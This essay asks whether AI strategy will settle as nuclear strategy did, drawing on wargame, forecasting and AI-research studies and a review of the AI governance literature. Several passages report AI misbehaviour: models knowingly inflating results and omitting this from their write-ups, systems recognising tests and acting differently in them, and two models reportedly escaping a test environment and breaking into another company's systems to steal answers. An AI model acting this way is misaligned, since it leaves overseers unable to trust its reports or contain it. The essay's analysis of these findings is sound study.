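*Today's AI Threat*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the threat from AI resembles nuclear winter more than a nuclear attack, because the harm is likely to spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. On that view, strategists who plan only for a sudden AI disaster are repeating an old mistake.

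### Which disagreements kept nuclear strategy from settling

Experts disagreed about Soviet intentions but still settled on the main nuclear ideas, because the central advice, to build a force that could survive a first strike, was the same either way. Such a force would deter Soviet leaders if they were aggressive, and if they were frightened, it would let Washington wait instead of striking first. The disagreement did keep experts from agreeing on how many weapons to buy and whether to trust a treaty. Differences over the probability of war mattered even less to the theory, because retaliation would do so much damage that deterrence worked over a wide range of estimates.

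AI strategists disagree about intentions and probabilities too, but their disagreement about effects is the larger obstacle to settling on a strategy. They dispute whether superintelligence is possible soon, whether people could control it, and whether it would give its owner power over nuclear-armed rivals, which Fearon doubts. The best policy depends on the answers. A national project to build superintelligence quickly might be sensible if people can control it and a rival is close behind, but it would be disastrous if nobody can control it. In nuclear strategy, a secure retaliatory force was a good policy under both views of Moscow. No AI policy yet seems as good under every threat model, although the transparency rules that both sides of the Asterisk essay support come closest.

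Probabilities also matter more when the effects are disputed. A decision to sabotage a rival's project can depend on a difference of a few percentage points in the estimated chance of catastrophe, and most researchers' estimates range from 0 to 70 percent.

All this is good evidence that AI experts will not agree soon. It is weaker evidence that many basic ideas remain to be found, because strategists can borrow ideas from existing fields to address several of the threats. Counterterrorism covers part of misuse, deterrence theory covers part of war between states, and constitutional lawyers have long studied how to prevent a seizure of power. Loss of control has fewer precedents, since earlier theories of strategy assumed that people made the dangerous decisions.

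Experts may come to agree on the danger over time, but an essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary* argues that nuclear strategists had time to adapt and that AGI will not allow it. More than 70 percent of the foreign policy experts whom Brandt and Segal surveyed thought that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for better governance. Such an accident might give strategists some of the shared proof that Hiroshima did, but probably of only one danger. For example, if terrorists used AI to start an epidemic, that would prove the threat of misuse but would not show whether people can control a superintelligence.

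## Experiments with AI systems as strategic reasoners

A government that wants to know whether people could control a superintelligence may well ask an AI system. Nuclear strategists had computers that tracked aircraft and calculated missile paths, but none that could judge what Soviet leaders wanted, propose treaty terms or come up with the idea of second-strike capability. AI systems can attempt all of these tasks, so they may change how people reason about strategy as well as the strategic problems they face.

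### Adviser, researcher and actor

An adviser helps someone with a particular decision, as Schelling did when his memo on Berlin reached President Kennedy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI adviser could still shape the options those people choose from.

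An AI system used for research produces general ideas that other people apply later. It can be wrong most of the time and still be valuable, as long as someone can pick out its good ideas. An AI system that advises leaders in a crisis has to be far more reliable, because they may act on its first answer.

Skill at strategy makes an AI system more useful if it is a loyal adviser, but more dangerous if it is an actor whose aims differ from its owner's. A government therefore can't judge whether to welcome the result of a test that measures only how well a system reasons.

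### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 two groups of researchers put language models into wargames and found that the models tended to escalate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with three later models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

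The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options, described only in words, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made it more extreme, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. A side won outright if it gained enough territory. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

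At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic threats |
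|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

The wins in the table exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it held back and lost every game against another model. With one, it used nuclear weapons in every game and usually won. If deadlines made no difference and its six wins were spread at random among its 12 games, all six would be in deadline games about 3 percent of the time, so the results are moderate evidence of a real change. But as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so something else in the scenarios may have caused the change.

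The models used some of Schelling's ideas without being instructed to. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, which built trust, but once it was choosing nuclear options, its actions were usually more extreme than its announcements. Nuclear threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them.

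The rules explain part of this. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so making concessions moved a player closer to defeat. The score counted territory but not ruined cities, and a game could have a winner even after an all-out nuclear attack. The scoring therefore left out most of the damage from retaliation that deterrence depends on. Claude's record is evidence of skill at the game, but a president who did the same might lose several cities.

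The three models played under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain why they behaved so differently. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini escalated quickly. Payne sees the same tendencies in his 2025 study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, and OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so badly hurt their scores. Since the 2025 study used older models, some of these differences may persist from one generation of models to the next.

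### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models on a task closer to an adviser's work. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control, preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. The researchers varied the country and the wording, then gave every version to eight models five times, shuffling the possible answers each time, which produced about 380,000 responses.

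In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended actual use in less than 2 percent of its answers, which looks very different from 20 games out of 21.

Repetition accounts for some of the gap. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each, for a total of about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the different models and the way each side reacted to the other. An adviser that seems cautious when asked one question could therefore still help produce a nuclear war over a long crisis.

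The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. An official who asked once could not tell that the next answer might be the opposite. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

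Details that a government might think unimportant changed the advice. When advising North Korea, the models recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different doctrines. A difference caused by the language of the reasoning is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in a language can strengthen restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

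Restraint in a crisis also does not predict cooperation elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it refused to join arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models did.

### From a game to a real crisis

An AI adviser in a real crisis would have secret intelligence, instructions from its government and people questioning its answers. It could also suggest options that nobody had listed. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation. If the only choices had been "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", some of those answers would have counted as refusals.

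A model may also treat an obvious exercise as a game, in which boldness has no real consequences. People can do the same, so a fair comparison would need experts to answer the same questions. Jensen and colleagues had no expert group. History is also a poor standard, because leaders of great powers have faced few severe nuclear crises. Payne suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may look strong only because no crisis has yet tested it enough.

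Both studies used models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so their exact rates are a poor guide to what an AI adviser would recommend now. The studies are better evidence that advice can change with the model, the country and the description of the problem. Strategists would then have to find out which AI system a rival uses and how that system reacts to a deadline. This resembles studying a foreign leader's character, except that an analyst could run a copy of the same system thousands of times.

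### Forecasts against professionals

A strategist's advice depends partly on forecasts, such as how likely a rival is to retaliate. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which AI bots estimate the probabilities of future events. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

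In the second quarter of 2025, the bots lost to the professionals by 20 points a question. By spring 2026 they were losing by 1.25, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to show that the professionals were better. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

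Other forecasting contests have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

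Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many ForecastBench questions are about things recorded in standard databases, such as interest rates or sports results, while decision-makers ask about other things. This matters for strategy because typical questions in the spring tournament were supplied to the forecasters and had clear answers within months. Examples include how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by 15 March.

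Strategic forecasts rarely get such quick feedback. The spring comparison used 99 questions from about four months. A strategist who made three verifiable predictions a year would need 33 years to make as many. Many strategic questions are never answered. If a government decides not to sabotage a rival's AI project, nobody learns whether the rival would have retaliated.

Good short-term forecasts would still help strategists apply existing ideas, though that is different from finding new ones. For example, bots could estimate when a rival's next data centre will open, which bears on a decision about sabotage.

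### Tests of AI as a researcher

No equally direct test exists for an AI system that does research on strategy. The nearest evidence comes from AI research, where experiments can show whether an idea works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

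GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models, which probably had the human paper in their training data, did better but still did not match the human method. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

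Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. Transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

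Epoch's researchers could catch this because they could inspect the runs and measure the methods again. Nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis, so if an AI system tried ten historical comparisons and reported only the one that supported its conclusion, a reader would have to know the history well to notice.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more of the work that matters to a strategist, including the choice of what to investigate. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the characters that language models can adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model has learned. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded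 the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

The authors rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

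Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, so those weren't peculiar to one model. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, describes plans for regular tests of the same kind, which should show how soon better models overcome the problem.

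One grader criticized an agent for trying a few signals, failing, and concluding that no useful signal existed. If agents made the same mistake in strategy, the field could look settled when it wasn't. A thousand agents could each try a weak version of a new idea, reject it, and report that there was nothing left to find.

Models show a similar gap in ordinary research work. Epoch AI tested leading models on its own employees' tasks, including planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

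AI has had its greatest research successes in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good. A proof checker could reject all 990 bad ones. A strategy expert who accepts 90 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones would keep nine good ideas and 99 bad ones. More AI labour would then give strategists more ideas to judge, and they would make progress only as fast as people could judge them.

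### Whether the advice serves its owner

Alignment has no real equivalent among the problems of nuclear weapons. Engineers had to make sure that a bomb would explode when a leader ordered it and at no other time. That was difficult, but a bomb has no aims and does not change its behaviour because it is being tested. An AI system may recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

Passing a test is much less reassuring when misaligned systems can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system is misaligned, and that an aligned system always passes. If only 20 percent of misaligned systems would pass, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2 percent. If 90 percent would pass, it lowers the chance only to about 9 percent.

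The experiments give mixed evidence about honesty. Epoch AI's models knowingly inflated their scores, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The deception in Payne's games is weaker evidence of bad aims, because the rules allowed it. The change in GPT-5.2 is more worrying for a tester, because a government that had tested the model only in crises without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made the model reluctant to escalate but didn't rule escalation out, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

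Human advisers have their own aims too, and presidents have long had to allow for generals who wanted larger forces. Leaders deal with this by asking several people who have different interests. This works less well with AI advisers if they share errors. Suppose five advisers are each wrong 20 percent of the time. The majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time if all five are copies that make the same errors. If half of each adviser's errors are common to all five, the majority is wrong about 11 percent of the time, and adding advisers cannot bring that below 10 percent.

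Evidence from forecasting suggests that AI systems share only some of their errors. In the spring tournament, the best bot on its own lost to the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots lost by about two, so combining them seems to have helped a little. Larger teams did worse, probably because the extra bots were less skilled. However, Jensen and colleagues found that all eight models advised states against building nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time. That advice may well be right, but nine governments have decided otherwise, and a leader who consulted all eight models would hardly ever hear the arguments that persuaded those governments.

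### Whether AI speeds settling or prevents it

AI strategy might settle faster than nuclear strategy did because few people work on AI macrostrategy, and AI systems could add to their work. If systems that were good at research multiplied that work tenfold, fifty years of thinking would take five. Nuclear strategists seem to have worked through the simple logic of their subject in about twenty years, and AI systems might work through a more complicated logic sooner.

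AI could help researchers find the basic ideas of strategy faster. Suppose 100 remain to be found, and researchers find 10 percent of the remaining ideas each year. After 20 years, about 12 are left. If AI raises the rate to 50 percent a year, reaching that point takes only three years. The opposing case is that AI also changes what strategists have to study.

Now suppose that new AI systems also create five new basic questions a year, each leading to one idea. Researchers who find 10 percent of the undiscovered ideas each year will eventually have a backlog of 50, and researchers who find 50 percent will have a backlog of ten. Both groups will then find five ideas a year for as long as new questions keep arriving at that rate. Better researchers clear the backlog sooner, but whether the field settles depends on the supply of new questions.

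Decades of new nuclear weapons produced few new basic ideas, which is a reason to expect few from new AI models. A new model might likewise change the numbers in a strategist's calculation but not the reasoning. But AI advisers may raise some new questions. If two rival governments consult copies of the same model, each can learn what advice the other is getting by asking its own copy. In Payne's games between copies, Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while GPT-5.2 never used a nuclear weapon. It isn't obvious whether identical advisers would make a crisis safer, and no Cold War theory covered this situation.

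The order in which AI learns skills also matters. It is currently better at engineering than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. If that continues, AI will speed up the development of new AI systems before it speeds up thinking about their consequences, and strategists will fall further behind. This is some reason to follow 80,000 Hours' advice not to leave the speculative questions for future AI tools.

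AI could also make experts agree without making them right. Kauk warned that language models may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. If strategists all consult similar models, they may adopt that consensus and leave good ideas undiscovered.

Researchers could test whether nuclear strategy settled because its questions ran out by training a model only on text written before 1946, describing the atomic bomb to it and asking how states should behave. If the model soon arrived at second-strike capability and arms control and then mostly repeated itself, the questions probably did run out, and AI labour could plausibly exhaust other subjects too. If experts judged that it had found important ideas that the golden age missed, the plateau would have more to do with the people who did the work. A failure would mean little, because a model trained on so much less text might reason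 badly.

Experts could test whether AI strategy is likely to settle early by comparing the work of successive models without knowing which model wrote what. If each new model mostly rediscovered its predecessor's ideas, even when asked to look for gaps, that would be evidence for early settling. Evidence against settling would be new models that kept producing ideas the experts valued, or main advice that reversed with each release. Neither result would mean much unless the experts also checked that the models had really looked for new ideas and had not given up after five hours.

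## What reviews of AI strategy writing show so far

If AI strategy is starting to settle, signs of this should appear in published work. Papers on how rivals might race to build superhuman AI, and how treaties might restrain them, go back at least to 2009. Hatz's review of 43 works covers the part of this literature that draws on nuclear history.

### How Hatz chose the works

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports. The search terms paired "artificial intelligence" with nuclear phrases such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace". To qualify, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, concepts or institutions. Hatz also searched the reference lists of qualifying works.

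The review leaves out works that discuss the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendation, and works that would only extend existing law to particular military uses of AI. These rules make sense for a review of lessons, but they favour writers who found the comparison useful, since a critique that dismissed it and recommended nothing would not be among the 43 works included.

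The works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development of the technology.** Grace's 2015 study of the physicist Leo Szilard found that his efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success at best. Ord concluded in 2022 that a leading AI project could not rely on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the last moment, because Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos.
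- **International security.** Stafford and colleagues combined a nuclear arms race with a patent race in a 2022 model. They found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
- **International institutions.** Many works discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, and most of them stress its limits. Baker argued in 2023 that inspectors could manage if they concentrated on chips.
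- **Domestic safety rules.** Researchers borrow from the regulation of nuclear power and aviation, for example by asking developers to show that certain risks stay below a set limit. This is the most optimistic group.

The differences these authors name most often are that AI is software, it advances very fast, private companies lead its development, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. Hatz's list does not include the number of rivals or the ability of AI systems to reason about strategy. These omissions are understandable, because most of the authors were asking whether a policy or an institution would transfer to AI, not whether ideas about AI would run out.

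### A comparison that keeps moving

Earlier works in the review mostly looked at the 1940s. More recent ones tend to focus on later events, such as the creation of the IAEA in 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the arms control treaties that followed. Hatz thinks this change probably reflects AI's rapid development, and suggests that the most relevant analogy "might shift faster than the research cycle".

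A historical study can be sound and still come too late for the decision it was meant to inform. Suppose a historian begins a two-year study while advanced AI is still hypothetical, when the physicists' attempts at secrecy in 1939 look like the right precedent. By the time the study appears, companies are selling the systems and governments want to know how to inspect a data centre, so the negotiations of the 1960s would be more useful. At the latest estimated rate, the length of tasks that AI can finish would have grown a hundredfold in those two years.

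The evidence for such a shift is thin. Hatz's examples of the earlier kind date from 2015, 2021 and 2022, and most of the later kind date from 2024. The pattern also has exceptions in both directions. Work on arms control for military AI appeared as early as 2016, and a 2025 RAND study revisited the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

Even a clear shift would be ambiguous evidence about whether AI strategy will settle. If AI strategists moved from the equivalent of nuclear strategy's 1939 stage to its 1968 stage in under ten years, they might be following the nuclear path quickly, in which case they would reach the plateau early. Or AI may not stay at any stage long enough for ideas about that stage to mature.

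### What nuclear history is good for

Critics say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that authors use nuclear history for three purposes, none of which requires the two technologies to be very similar.

Nuclear theories of deterrence and stability give people a vocabulary for describing rivalry with very high stakes and for saying exactly where AI differs. Hatz's main example of a nuclear concept rebuilt for AI is MAIM, or deterrence by sabotage.

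The nuclear comparison can also warn governments about policies likely to fail. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because the plan looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, so the RAND study warns that rivals will not think an AI treaty fair if it locks in one country's lead. Differences between the technologies can make the comparison more valuable as a warning, because they can help a government see that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software before trying it.

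Finally, it widens the range of options people will discuss. Niels Bohr raised international control of atomic energy with Churchill and Roosevelt, and an official American report in 1946 proposed that nations give up a good deal of sovereignty to achieve it. These precedents make a proposal for an international monopoly over computing power sound less eccentric.

This is a good defence of borrowing, though the last of the three purposes is the weakest. A precedent can make a proposal respectable without making it workable, and the boldest nuclear plans all failed.

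Borrowing ideas from nuclear strategy can be useful, but it does not support a prediction that AI strategy will settle. A strategist who borrows the idea of second-strike capability can compare it with the facts about AI and drop it if it does not fit. Predicting that AI strategy will plateau as nuclear strategy did requires much more, because whatever stopped the flow of nuclear ideas must also be at work in AI. Differences between the two fields can therefore be informative and still weaken the prediction. For example, Hatz's finding that the IAEA's methods would not suit software is useful, but it gives no reason to expect that strategists will soon run out of ideas about inspecting software, and Hatz does not predict that they will.

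Borrowing from nuclear strategy can even make AI strategy look more settled than it is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main framework, partly because deterrence concepts offer "shared intuitions within the AI community". It sets aside chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards to avoid fragmenting its argument. That choice is reasonable in a short paper, but if most authors make it, ideas that fit nuclear terms will spread more easily than better ideas that don't.

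### Five ideas and their ancestors

Another way to look for settling is to take ideas that AI strategists are discussing now and find out how old they are.

The idea of a dangerous race is among the oldest in AI strategy writing. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an AI race might be winner-takes-all, because a state only months behind could fall many technological generations behind once AI began to improve itself. They expected the most optimistic or careless developers to take the lead. They also warned that a system might seem benevolent in safety tests but cause great harm once it was more powerful.

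*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race formally. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

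If nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Reducing enmity to 0.75 lowers the chance with two teams to 33 percent. More information can increase the risk. With two teams and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability.

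Two of the model's results bear on later arguments. When μ is close to zero, so that skipping precautions matters far more than skill, every team abandons all precautions, even though all of them would be better off if none did. This is close to the "suicide region" in Tan's 2025 model, although Tan adds the contrast with nuclear deterrence. The result about information also bears on Kreps's case for a quick, open race, but it doesn't refute her, because she was mainly worried about war and the model covers only accidents.

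Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of racing: that a rival wins, that the race starts a war, and that people lose control of AI. They call the third new compared with past arms races, but it was already prominent in the 2011 abstract. They can add evidence that current AI systems often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently in them, which was speculation in 2011. The three researchers also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and blame American companies and officials for much of the talk of a race.

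Ideas about chips have changed more. Shulman and Armstrong saw computers as part of the difficulty, because a treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of machines and scientists across whole countries. By 2018, Hwang saw the same hardware as an opportunity. His *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* called it a "tangible point of control", though perhaps not a permanent one. Sastry and colleagues made the full case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Hatz's summary, governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

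Recent papers describe how this control could weaken. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, depending on the estimate. If a dangerous model now needs 1,000 times as much computing power as a small, unmonitored cluster can supply, that gap would close in about six years at the slow rate and 20 months at the fast one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who spread a training run across many sites. A regulator who found one site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger operation. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that models can also gain ability by using more computing power when they answer questions, which limits on training do not cover.

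The idea of deterrence by sabotage is more recent. In 2022 work included in Hatz's review, Baum and colleagues suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The MAIM proposal of March 2025 instead relied on each side's infrastructure being vulnerable to attack to keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

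Proposals for international control still have the same aim, but the objections to them have become more specific. Shulman and Armstrong thought a treaty would be more valuable for AI than for nuclear weapons but harder to enforce, because a country that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one such proposal. IAEA inspectors can measure and account for nuclear material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no equivalent method for AI capabilities, and warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's structure without having the knowledge that makes it work.

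The demand to slow AI down is at least as old as the other demands. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) notes that several authors had already called for regulation to slow the field and allow more time for safety. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

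By July 2026 the people asking included employees of the leading companies. According to figures quoted by thezvi, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the industry had been alarmed shortly before, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to their test.

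| Idea | Early statement | Statement from 2025–2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous races | Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | Rendall and colleagues, 2026 | Formal models, and evidence about real systems and governments |
| Control of chips | Hwang, 2018 | *The Closing Window*, 2026 | Technical progress threatens a method that looked strong in 2024 |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Baum and colleagues, 2022 | The MAIM proposal, 2025 | Exposure to attack became the safeguard instead of the problem |
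| International control | Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | *An International Agreement*, 2025 | Critics can say more exactly what inspectors would be unable to measure |
| Paced development | Authors cited by Shulman, 2009 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 2026 | Company employees now ask for it, and ask for the tools first |

### New ideas, new conditions or new priorities

Three of the five ideas were in print by 2011, and most of the later work on those three applies them to new conditions. Paced development is mainly a change of priority, and events seem to have prompted it more than any new argument did. MAIM is the best candidate for a new idea, though it combines older ones.

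The table cannot show whether any ideas are wholly new, because every row needs an early statement, which a new idea would not have. 80,000 Hours reports that work on AI risk has expanded well beyond its original focus on misalignment, to topics such as gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI, and the governance of digital beings. Gradual disempowerment looks like a real addition to the 2011 abstract, which was about sudden accidents and seizures of power. Other topics are older than they seem, since the abstract already included permanent totalitarianism and the question of whether AI systems would have the features that give human lives moral value.

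One can therefore argue that the core questions were in place early and that later work has only refined them. Even the case for racing fits this view. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it for safety. Thirteen years earlier, Shulman and Armstrong had observed that a power with a decisive advantage might use it to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps. Their most obvious omission was the role of companies, which a reader pointed out in a comment under the abstract, using IBM as the example.

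This reading is largely right about the questions, but nuclear history suggests that it may not hold for the answers. In 1958 a reviewer could have said that the main question of nuclear strategy, how to deter an attack, had been in print since Brodie's book of 1946. Wohlstetter's article on surviving a first strike followed in 1959, and Schelling and Halperin's book on arms control in 1961. Both refined Brodie's question and changed what a sensible government would build. The papers on chips show that refining a question can still change the advice in AI too.

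Experts show less sign of coming to agree. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, surveyed existing strategy documents and set out six archetypal strategies for the United States. They also list several "no-regret" steps, so there is some common ground on where to begin.

AI strategy also continues to attract attention. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2013 model of racing, and the Global Priorities Institute have both closed, but 80,000 Hours lists about a dozen other organisations where people can do macrostrategy research, including Forethought and the AI Futures Project.

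### What the published record leaves out

Hatz searched only for works in English, so the review covers little Chinese strategic thought. Work inside AI companies is a larger gap. 80,000 Hours notes that teams at some of them may do macrostrategy, and a company has good reasons not to publish an analysis of when it would stop training a model or how it expects a rival to react. If the best new ideas are in unpublished documents, the field will look more settled from the public record than it is.

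People who look for earlier versions of an idea also tend to find them. They can mistake a sentence from 2011 about monitoring computers for an early version of a detailed plan for inspecting data centres, although working out the details was most of the work.

The record is also short, at about 17 years from Shulman's paper to the end of 2026. Historians of nuclear strategy have had some 60 years since the golden age to see that few basic ideas followed. If new basic ideas about AI arrived at random, once every five years on average, there would be a 55 percent chance (e^(−3/5)) of seeing none in a given three-year period, so three years without one would be almost no evidence of a plateau. The chance would fall to 5 percent for a 15-year period.
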